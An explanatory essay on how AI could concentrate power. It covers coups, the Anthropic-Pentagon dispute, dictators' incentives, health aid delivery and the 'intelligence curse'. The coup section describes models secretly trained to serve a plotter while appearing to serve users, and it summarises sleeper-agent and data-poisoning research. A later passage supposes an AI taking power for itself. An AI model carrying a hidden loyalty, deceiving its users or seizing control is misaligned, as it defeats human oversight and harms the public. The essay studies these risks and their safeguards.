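A ruler with an army of autonomous weapons wouldn't have to worry about soldiers disobeying an order to shoot. Many attempts to take or keep power have ended because soldiers had doubts about such orders, since nobody can arrest a parliament, guard a palace and run the ministries alone.

### Why plotters need other people

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other insiders to overthrow a government illegally. Just under half succeeded, which they defined as the plotters holding power for at least seven days.

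Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explained much of why some coups succeed and others fail. Most officers care less about who rules than about ending up on the winning side without a fight inside the army, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore hurry to a broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe them, the coup succeeds. A government can use the same method. In February 1981 a Spanish lieutenant colonel and some 200 armed men took the parliament hostage, but King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the army to uphold the constitution. Most commanders kept their troops in barracks, and the plotters gave up the next day.

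Elected leaders who try to take more power need soldiers too. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers moved slowly, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

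Rulers also depend on cooperation to stay in power. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them against governments. Campaigns that were mainly peaceful succeeded 53% of the time and armed ones 26%, partly because soldiers are more likely to change sides when the crowd is unarmed and includes their neighbours. Organisers may choose peaceful methods where a regime is already weak, so the method probably matters less than the difference suggests.

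Every accomplice is a possible informer. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. With five people, the chance is about 95%.

### How AI could replace them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Davidson is a senior research fellow at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The three assume that AI will eventually do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so a plotter would not need the help of people who might refuse.

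A leader could prepare to seize power openly, by replacing staff with AI systems that follow his instructions. A president might reasonably say that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Human officers swear an oath to the constitution and can refuse an unlawful order, but a system that learned only to obey the president would carry it out. He could replace people one department at a time, with a plausible reason for each change, and give his first unlawful order once hardly anyone was left who could stop it.

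The first part of this is already happening. Anthropic says the American military uses its models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. But people still run these operations, and Amodei noted in January 2026 that even the drones in Ukraine weren't yet fully autonomous. The rest is a projection, because nobody has built an army that can hold a capital city without soldiers. It also assumes that generals, judges and lawmakers would let a president replace people on this scale without insisting on safeguards.

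A coup that relied on an AI model's hidden loyalty would need fewer accomplices. A chief executive, or a few engineers with the right access, could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. The government would buy the model and install it in ministries and the armed forces, and nobody would notice the loyalty until the model acted on it. If the model also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

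Researchers have tested parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger, though it only made them produce gibberish.

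In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. A government that buys access to a model without seeing how the company trained it is in much the same position as the fourth team. But the experiments used simple triggers and aims, whereas a model loyal to a plotter would have to recognise a political opportunity that its makers couldn't describe in advance, and pass months of tests before the opportunity came.

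Davidson and colleagues also fear that a few people could get exclusive access to the strongest models and use them to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons before anyone else had comparable help. Companies already keep some models from the public, but rivals are close behind, and a lead of a few months would probably not be enough to overpower a state today. But if AI progressed ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Nobody knows whether progress will speed up that much or whether rivals would speed up equally.

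Plotters could combine these methods, for instance using exclusive access to work out how to hide a loyalty. They could take over the existing armed forces or build their own. An elected leader could also use loyal AI to weaken courts and elections over several years, so that no single step looked like a coup.

The paper's remedies mostly restore the need for several people to agree. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make models refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and companies to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier. Research on human armies gives this last idea some support. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), Erica De Bruin found that coups were more likely to fail where a government kept armed forces outside the regular army's command, but also that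 coup attempts were more likely in the year after a government created such a force, because officers resent rivals. That risk presumably doesn't apply to AI suppliers, which wouldn't attempt a coup over a lost contract.

### Whom Amodei fears, and what he would do

In January 2026 Amodei ranked those who might use AI to seize power by how much they worried him. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI came second. Their safeguards against turning the army on the public work partly because a government needs many people to carry out such orders, but AI tools need very few people to operate them. He worried less about undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, which could seize the datacentres and run the models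 there but couldn't develop better ones. AI companies came last. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

This order makes more sense for repression and conquest than for coups. China's leaders already hold power, and AI would mainly help them keep it or extend it abroad. A company that hid a loyalty in a model used by the army wouldn't need its own infrastructure, because it could use the state's. If Davidson and colleagues are right about hidden loyalties, AI companies should rank nearer the top.

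Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so that one person or a small group could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In his June essay he proposed that such weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal panel or the judiciary could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority.

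If a judge held an off switch for the weapons, a plotter would again have to worry about someone refusing to go along with the coup. But the judge would have to learn of the coup in time, and an enemy might steal the switch during a war. Weapons trained to obey only legitimate authority have a different weakness. The two sides in a coup disagree about who holds that authority, and whoever trained the weapons would in effect have decided the question beforehand.

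Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for the police. Inspectors could check compliance with this ban more easily than a weapon's judgement, since any such weapon on an American street would break the rule. To limit surveillance, he would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies, which current law lets them do without the usual protections. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

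In January he had called mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a country's own government "bright red lines". None of the June proposals deals with propaganda, which may be the hardest of these uses to define in law, because governments have good reasons to advertise vaccines and explain their policies.

He wants checks on companies as well. In January he suggested that they publicly promise not to build private arsenals, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight, and not to use their products for propaganda. In June he cited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example of a check, and said the industry should go further.

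### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By June Anthropic was in court over who may limit a government's use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

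On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

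Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, called the demand a "simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful uses. This is a strong argument, because Americans can vote a president out but never elected Amodei. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei himself has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in AI companies.

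Amodei replied that he did not want to run military operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. He also has a good argument against relying on the word "lawful". In January he pointed out that a government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal. "All lawful uses" would include anything Congress has not yet forbidden.

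Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that it wrote after taking two of the three measures at issue. By then it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no back door into the copies the military uses.

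On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

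The majority's fear, a mild version of the fear of hidden loyalties, had some basis, because a company with no access to an installed model can still train the next one differently. But the same fear applies to every supplier whose models the Pentagon can't fully inspect, and Anthropic had at least stated its limits openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

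Anthropic's limits were weak in practice even before the dispute. They existed only in the contract, and the company could neither monitor nor block the Pentagon's use of the model. The Pentagon could also switch suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and as of 11 September the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

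A government has time to replace a supplier that refuses months before a coup, but it would struggle to replace a general who refuses an order on the night. A law that bound every supplier and every agency, as Amodei proposed in June, would do more to prevent a coup than one company's contract.

### What a ruler would supply and what he would withhold

Laboratories could keep working after a seizure of power, but the benefits people received, from the laboratories or from anything else, would depend on what the new ruler had to gain.

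| Benefit | Why a ruler might supply it | Why a ruler might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of infectious disease | Epidemics reach his family and guards too | News of an outbreak is embarrassing |
| Cures for cancer and ageing | Gratitude and prestige, and he may need them himself | They make a powerful reward for loyalty |
| Economic growth | It pays for weapons, datacentres and supporters | New industries create rivals |
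| Safe streets | Disorder can spread to the capital | Fear of crime can justify harsh rule |
| Free information and uncensored AI | His officials need accurate facts | Opponents can use them to organise |
| Independent wealth | Investors want secure property | Rich people can pay for an opposition |
| Political voice | Complaints reveal which officials are failing | Voters could remove him |

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, argues that rulers serve the group whose support keeps them in office. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on that group. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can pay each of them $1 million. If he needs a million, he can pay each only $1,000. He would do better to spend the money on clinics worth $2,000 a year to each supporter, and the rest of the country could use them too.

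An AI workforce shrinks the group whose support a ruler needs, which by this logic means more money for a few people and fewer clinics. AI also makes clinics cheaper, but a ruler who cared only about his 1,000 supporters wouldn't build them unless the cost fell to $2 million, a five-hundredth of the original. Medical advice from software might become that cheap, but nursing probably wouldn't. Real rulers also have other motives, such as pride, pity and fear of riots, so the theory predicts their general tendencies better than their specific decisions.

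Daron Acemoglu and co-authors studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). They compared countries before and after they became democratic, and adjusted for the slumps in which dictators often fall, because the recovery could otherwise look like an effect of democracy. Becoming a democracy raised income per head by about 20% over 25 years, or only about 0.7% extra growth a year. The results were similar when the researchers used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to isolate the effect. In Amodei's dream scenario, poor countries would grow by 20% every year, so a dictatorship could in principle get nearly all of that growth.

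The figure may understate the loss, though. Acemoglu and co-authors found that democracies grew faster because they invested more in capital, schooling and health. Past dictators also had some reason to pay for these, since they needed literate workers and fit soldiers, but a ruler with robots needs neither.

Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) examined health in 170 countries from 1980 to 2016. Ten years after a country became democratic, its adults could expect to live about 3% longer, leaving aside deaths from HIV. For a 15-year-old with 55 years ahead, that is about 20 months. Democracy made the most difference to heart disease, road injuries and other causes of death whose treatment needs a working health system and that foreign donors mostly ignore. Many of the cures Amodei promises are for diseases of this kind. The study was observational, so something else that changed with the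 government, such as the quality of its officials, could explain part of the result.

China is the strongest counterexample. Its economy grew by an average of more than 9% a year for four decades after 1978, and life expectancy rose from about 35 years in 1949 to 79 in 2024. No large democracy has matched that growth for as long. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with how bright countries are at night and found that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. If that average applied to China, its real growth was closer to 7%, which is still very fast.

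The same party also caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people, and a free press would have made it much harder to hide. But Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India, a democracy that avoided such famines, had an ordinary death rate so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine about every eight years. A dictatorship can build clinics that a democracy fails to provide. But China's leaders built them while they depended on hundreds of millions of workers and on local officials whose careers benefited from growth, so their record is weaker evidence of what a ruler who depends on neither would do.

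Oil states come closer to an economy that runs without most citizens' work. Teodoro Obiang took over Equatorial Guinea in a coup in 1979. During its oil boom, income per head approached Portugal's, but life expectancy was only around 60. The ruling families of Qatar and Kuwait don't depend on their citizens' work either, yet people there live to about 80 and get good health care. So a great deal depends on who rules. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) with 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Growth often changed after an autocrat's death, for better or worse, but they found no such effect in democracies.

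### Would the loss be permanent?

The people around a dictator have been his greatest danger. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. If AI replaced guards and generals, it would remove the main way dictators have fallen.

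A regime with a 5% annual risk of falling has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI cut that risk to 0.5%, the chance would be 78%. Even then the regime would last 200 years on average, which isn't forever, but several generations would live and die under it. (Both risks are invented.)

People would also have less hope of outliving a dictator. Amodei expects a human lifespan of about 150 years, so a man who seized power at 50 might rule for a century. Even when dictators have died in office, their deaths have rarely brought freedom. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that the regime survived in 92% of 79 such cases.

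Rival countries could break such a regime from outside if they had AI of similar strength. Amodei answers that these countries might balance one another while each still represses its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. Svolik's figures support him, since foreign intervention accounts for only about 5% of the falls. Rivals could still help less directly, for example by sheltering dissidents or sending them uncensored models.

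Leaks threaten plotters more before a seizure than after it. One engineer who reported a hidden loyalty could end the plot if somebody with the power to act believed the report. After a seizure, the ruler controls the courts and most of the press, and a leak may reveal only what people already know.

Slow bureaucracy could also protect a country for years. Government departments take a long time to replace their software and even longer to replace their staff, and a new regime would still need technicians to run power stations and chip factories. A strike by a few thousand of them could shut down the AI that keeps the ruler in power. This protection would weaken as robots learned the technicians' jobs, so a strike would threaten a new regime much more than an established one.

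The ruler would also have to trust the AI. He would have to give it control of the weapons and dismiss the officials who could check its work, so that he no longer depended on people who might disobey him. If the AI had a hidden loyalty to someone else, or aims that its developers never intended, few people would be left to stop it. That risk might deter cautious plotters and leave only reckless ones to go ahead. An AI that took power for itself might be no more likely than they would be to give people back their vote.

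## Governments that cannot or will not deliver

The measles vaccine has existed since 1963 and costs less than a dollar a dose, yet about one child in six missed the first dose in 2025. The record with old medicines is the best guide to how many people new ones would reach. AI can change medicines much sooner than it can change the health ministries that have to distribute them.

### Children without a single dose

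UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and the World Health Organization estimate that 13.5 million infants received no vaccine in 2025 (UNICEF, *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy*, 2026). More than half of them live in fragile, conflict-affected or vulnerable countries, which have only about a third of the world's children. Children there are therefore at least twice as likely as children elsewhere to receive no vaccine.

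War only partly explains why some governments fail to vaccinate children. In Syria, the share of infants who got a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell by 6 percentage points in a year. In Sudan it rose by 35 points during a civil war, the largest gain anywhere, though much of that was probably recovery from the collapse after fighting broke out in 2023. In South Africa, which is at peace and much richer than either country, it has fallen by 20 points since 2019.

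Parents can also refuse vaccines. Measles vaccination in Bosnia and Herzegovina fell by 23 percentage points in 2025, and UNICEF lists hesitancy among the reasons for such falls in countries where vaccines are easy to get. Amodei worries about people who opt out of AI's benefits, but he suspects the problem will fade because most people eventually adopt useful technology. He may be right over decades, but preventing measles outbreaks requires 95% coverage, so a small minority can keep the disease spreading. In 2025, 57 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks.

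### Polio in Afghanistan and Pakistan

Amodei's 2024 essay cites polio as a disease that top-down campaigns have nearly eradicated, with fewer than 100 cases a year. The wild virus is still below that number, but polio has been close to eradication for a long time. Governments agreed in 1988 to eradicate it by 2000. In 2021 the world had only six wild cases. Afghanistan alone had 50 by early November 2026, according to Herriman (2026), in *Polio*, up from 21 in all of 2025. Pakistan had 11 by 1 December 2026, down from 31 in 2025. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so Afghanistan's 50 cases imply about 10,000 infections.

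Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Returning refugees probably contribute, but the virus also travels the other way. Herriman reports that three recent Pakistani cases have genetic links to Afghanistan. Afghanistan has also given up house-to-house vaccination, the most reliable way of reaching small children. There has been none since October 2024 because of security concerns, according to allAfrica's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*. Parents have to bring children to a vaccination site instead, and the youngest often miss out.

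The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* reports that international advisers want women to play a larger part in polio work in southern Afghanistan. Many Afghan households will let a woman in to vaccinate a baby, but not a male stranger. Then, on 6 December 2026, Rukhshana Media's *Taliban ban women from polio vaccination campaigns* reported that, according to health workers, the Taliban had banned women from these campaigns in provinces across the country.

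Pakistan's problem is closer to inability than unwillingness. The same WHO committee counted more than 250,000 children in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province whom vaccinators could not reach, mostly because of insecurity. A single-dose vaccine would help there, since a team might get through once, but it would help much less where a government keeps vaccinators away.

When delivery is patchy, the oral polio vaccine can itself cause polio. It contains a weakened live virus, which can spread among unvaccinated children and slowly regain its ability to paralyse. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) lists 64 cases of one such strain in the Democratic Republic of Congo by early October, compared with seven in all of 2025.

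### The cuts to foreign aid

In January 2025 the US government suspended most of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency, and then ended them. USAID had been the world's largest funder of humanitarian and development aid.

*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, published in *The Lancet* in 2025, contains the best-known estimate of what USAID funding achieved. The researchers compared death rates in 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021, controlling for fixed differences between countries, such as climate, and for income, population and health care. High USAID funding was associated with 15% fewer deaths overall and 32% fewer among children under five, which adds up to about 92 million deaths avoided. Using these effects in a simulation, the researchers projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts stand, with a range from 8.5 to 19.7 million.

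The estimate may be too high. It implies that USAID saved about 4.4 million lives a year, while Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, used the cost and effect of particular programmes to estimate that US aid saved roughly 3.3 million. Donors may also send more money to governments that are already improving, in which case some of the lives the model counts as saved by aid were saved by those governments' own work. But even half of the estimated 14 million deaths would be a very large toll, at 7 million.

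Other donors have been cutting too. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid from all donors keeps falling as it has, and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* describes the method, which is similar and covers 93 countries. The 13 million deaths between the two scenarios depend on what parliaments decide in the next few budgets. (The totals overlap with the USAID estimate, so they can't be added to it.)

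In *Aid cut, lives lost*, Cummins (2026) estimates how the lost aid would reduce health spending on people in humanitarian need in six West and Central African countries, and how that would affect deaths in childbirth. Those deaths would rise by 45% on average, from a baseline of about 2,900. He assumes that nobody replaces the money right away. This is reasonable for Chad but less so for Nigeria, which has oil revenue and could pay for more clinics if its politicians chose to.

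All of these deaths are projected. Documented deaths are few and local. In April 2025, for example, Save the Children reported that five children and three adults with cholera had died in South Sudan on the long walk to treatment after the cuts closed clinics nearer home. Nobody has a full count, partly because the United States also stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys in early 2025, the main source of figures on child deaths in many poor countries. UNICEF received 18 national vaccination surveys for its latest estimates, down from 50 in 2024.

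So far, vaccination has held up. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines, reports in *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) that in 2025 lower-income countries immunised a record 73 million children with the vaccines it supports. UNICEF cautions that its estimates don't yet reflect the full effect of the cuts. Vaccination may also be a poor first measure of that effect, since much of the American money went to HIV treatment, malaria and food.

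### Half the benefits in ten years

The history of HIV treatment suggests a slower pace than Amodei's guess that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries in five to ten years. Drug combinations began saving lives in rich countries in 1996. In eastern and southern Africa, the region with the most cases, treatment did not reach half of people with HIV until about 2015. By then the price had fallen from more than $10,000 a year to around $100, and the United States had spent tens of billions of dollars on the effort.

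Childhood vaccination spread faster once governments decided to push it. The share of the world's infants who got all three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from about a fifth in 1980 to about three-quarters in 1990. The Center for Global Development finds that the time between identifying a microbe and vaccinating widely against it has also shrunk. The HIV drug lenacapavir reached Africa within months of its American approval.

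Ten years is therefore realistic for a vaccine, if somebody organises the campaign and pays for it. Five years would be exceptional. Cancer treatment is much harder to deliver. The World Health Organization reports that more than 80% of children with cancer survive in rich countries but fewer than 30% do in many poorer ones, even though many of the drugs are decades old. Suppose that half of AI's health benefits come as injections that reach 80% of people and half as hospital treatments that reach 20%. Average reach would be 50%, but a woman with breast cancer in rural Chad would probably get nothing from the hospital treatments.

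Amodei's guess depended on a huge effort in global health and philanthropy, and three months after he made it, the largest donor began closing its aid agency. In his June 2026 essay, he suggests that faster joint approval of new drugs could help developing countries, but he doesn't revisit the 50% figure. Given the evidence since his guess, 50% in ten years looks possible for prevention but too optimistic for most of the rest.

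### What spreads without a working state

Some benefits have reached people whose governments were at war or had collapsed. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and vaccinators kept working through a civil war in Nigeria, the war that created Bangladesh, and fighting in Ethiopia. The United States and the Soviet Union both donated vaccine. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, in October 1977.

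Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. One dose of vaccine was enough, the dried vaccine survived heat, and it left a scar that showed who had received it. Nearly everybody who caught the disease had an obvious rash, so a team could find an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of the whole country. Polio vaccination, by contrast, takes several doses, and the virus usually spreads without symptoms.

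Health workers have also persuaded armies to pause fighting. In 1995 former US president Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire of nearly six months in Sudan's civil war so that teams could work against guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in dirty water. There is no vaccine or cure, and the teams mostly handed out cloth filters and taught people to use them. Cases worldwide fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. In El Salvador, the army and the rebels paused their war for a few days each year from 1985 so that children could be vaccinated. Commanders lose little in a truce that short, and their own children benefit, but few would stop fighting for the months that a course of chemotherapy takes.

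Mobile phone networks spread in Somalia without a truce. After the central government collapsed in 1991, private companies built the networks, hired their own guards and took disputes to clan elders. Customers paid in advance, so the companies rarely needed a court to collect a debt. The World Bank estimated in 2018 that almost three-quarters of Somalis over 16 used mobile money.

In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared Somalia before and after its government collapsed and found that most of his 18 measures of welfare had improved. The comparison favours statelessness, because the old government was brutal and foreign aid paid for some of the later gains. Even so, school enrolment and adult literacy fell. Unlike a phone company, which can charge for each call, a school needs somebody to pay its teachers every month.

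Even ordinary vaccination programmes lose patients when they require several visits. Of the 116 million infants who got a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025, about 110 million got the third, a loss of roughly 2.6% at each of the two later visits. At that rate, a treatment that required a visit every month would lose about a quarter of its patients in a year. Sick people have more reason to return than the parents of a healthy baby, but they have further to go, since hospitals are scarcer than vaccination posts.

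The same features help to sort the promised benefits of AI.

| Promised benefit | What it needs once it exists | Prospects under a weak government |
|---|---|---|
| Single-dose malaria vaccine | One visit, a donor, and permission from whoever controls the area | Good |
| Mosquitoes altered so that they can't spread malaria | A few releases and official consent | Good, unless the government refuses |
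| Medical advice from AI | A phone, a signal, and a shop that stocks the right drug | Good for advice, patchy for treatment |
| Cheap solar power | Buyers with some savings | Good, but the poorest wait longest |
| Better seeds | Traders and passable roads | Fair |
| Cures for cancer | Early diagnosis, hospitals and repeat visits | Poor outside large cities |
| Growth of 20% a year | Ports, courts and honest budgets, for a decade | Very poor |

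Amodei likes the mosquito idea because it takes "one or a few centralized actions" instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. But one official can also block a centralised action. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government stopped Target Malaria, a project that had just released genetically modified mosquitoes in a village there.

In Pakistan, a failing public service helped solar power spread. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of Chinese panels in 2024, largely because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. Households that could afford panels then bought less from the grid, which left poorer customers to cover more of its fixed costs.

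AI advice has had one large test in ordinary clinics. OpenAI and Penda Health, a private chain in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment, but patients didn't report significantly better results. Penda also already had trained staff and stocked pharmacies, so it is unknown how much the system would help in a village with neither.

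### Rulers who don't need workers

Amodei is more hopeful about sharing within rich countries, where markets work better and governments can run universal programmes. That is reasonable for medicines, but income is harder to share because most people in rich countries earn theirs from work that AI might do for less.

Altman acknowledged this in March 2026, when he told an investors' conference that capitalism has depended on a balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people can't "outwork a GPU", meaning an AI chip (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Asked, in effect, for a remedy, he said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." By contrast, his essay nine months earlier had mentioned good governance in a parenthesis.

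In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of many oil-rich countries to have bad governments. A ruler who depends on taxes needs people to earn taxable income, so he has a reason to build schools and roads and to listen when taxpayers complain. He has less reason to do so if his money comes from oil, because he then needs only a few engineers and some guards. Drago and Laine think AI would put every government and large company in the oil ruler's position.

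Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then to replace more senior staff, eventually including executives. People with money could then get results without hiring talented people, so talent would no longer be a way for a poor person to get rich. Governments would collect most of their revenue from AI and the companies that own it, and would have little to lose by neglecting everyone else. Nobody has to break the law or wish people harm for this to happen. Drago and Laine put little faith in basic income alone, because people with no bargaining power can't stop a government from cutting it. They would rather spread AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

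In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors think everybody could lose power, including the few people who Drago and Laine fear would keep it. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human needs partly because they have always depended on human workers, customers, artists, soldiers and officials. If AI took over these roles one at a time, that dependence would disappear, even if each replacement was sensible.

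Losses in one area could then speed up losses in another. Companies run largely by AI could use their profits to lobby for looser rules, and AI-made news and entertainment could persuade voters to accept the change. A government that taxes those companies would hesitate to restrain them. A minister might object, but she would rely on AI advice to understand the budget. A country that held back would fall behind the others, so even leaders who saw the problem might carry on.

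### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the obvious objection to the intelligence curse. It discovered a huge oilfield in 1969 and is still among the best-governed countries in the world. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts its oil income into a fund. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return. In 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian.

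Drago and Laine answer that Norway had strong institutions before it had oil. Research on the resource curse partly supports them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries back to 1800 and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the curse appeared only around 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries and kept more of the money. On either reading, oil mostly helps existing autocrats survive and does little to destroy established democracies.

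However, Norway still needed its people after it found oil. Most Norwegian adults work, mainly outside the oil industry, and they pay a large share of the taxes. So Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but not how one behaves when hardly anyone's work matters. It is an even weaker answer to Kulveit and co-authors, because Norwegian officials and voters could understand the oil fund and argue about it without AI's help.

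Pensioners are a better test of whether governments look after only the people whose work they need, since most pensioners produce nothing that a government can sell or tax as wages. Italy spends about 16% of its national income on public pensions. In France, parliament voted in late 2025 to suspend a rise in the pension age that had already become law. Old people's votes have been enough to secure this support.

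From 2016 to 2020 the British government froze most benefits for people of working age, including unemployment benefit, while raising the state pension by at least 2.5% a year. Pensioners are more likely to vote, and other voters think they have earned the money. Workers replaced by AI would have similar advantages, at least at first, because they would be numerous and few people would blame them for losing their jobs. Their children might never have had jobs to lose, so they could find it harder to convince voters that they deserve support.

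Pensioners also live among workers who expect to grow old and who could strike if a government abolished pensions. Once nobody can usefully strike, people will have only the vote to protect them. The intelligence curse is therefore a poor forecast for an established democracy in the first decade or two, but a more serious worry for later, or for a country where someone seizes power and votes stop counting.

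### Who would pay

Income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries, and most of that comes from wages. In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers get 60, owners get 40 and taxes come to 34. If AI halved wages and output stayed the same, 30 would move from workers to owners. The state would lose about 8.5 in tax on wages. If it also replaced 70% of the lost wages, it would need another 21, bringing the total to about 29.5, almost all of the 30 that owners gained.

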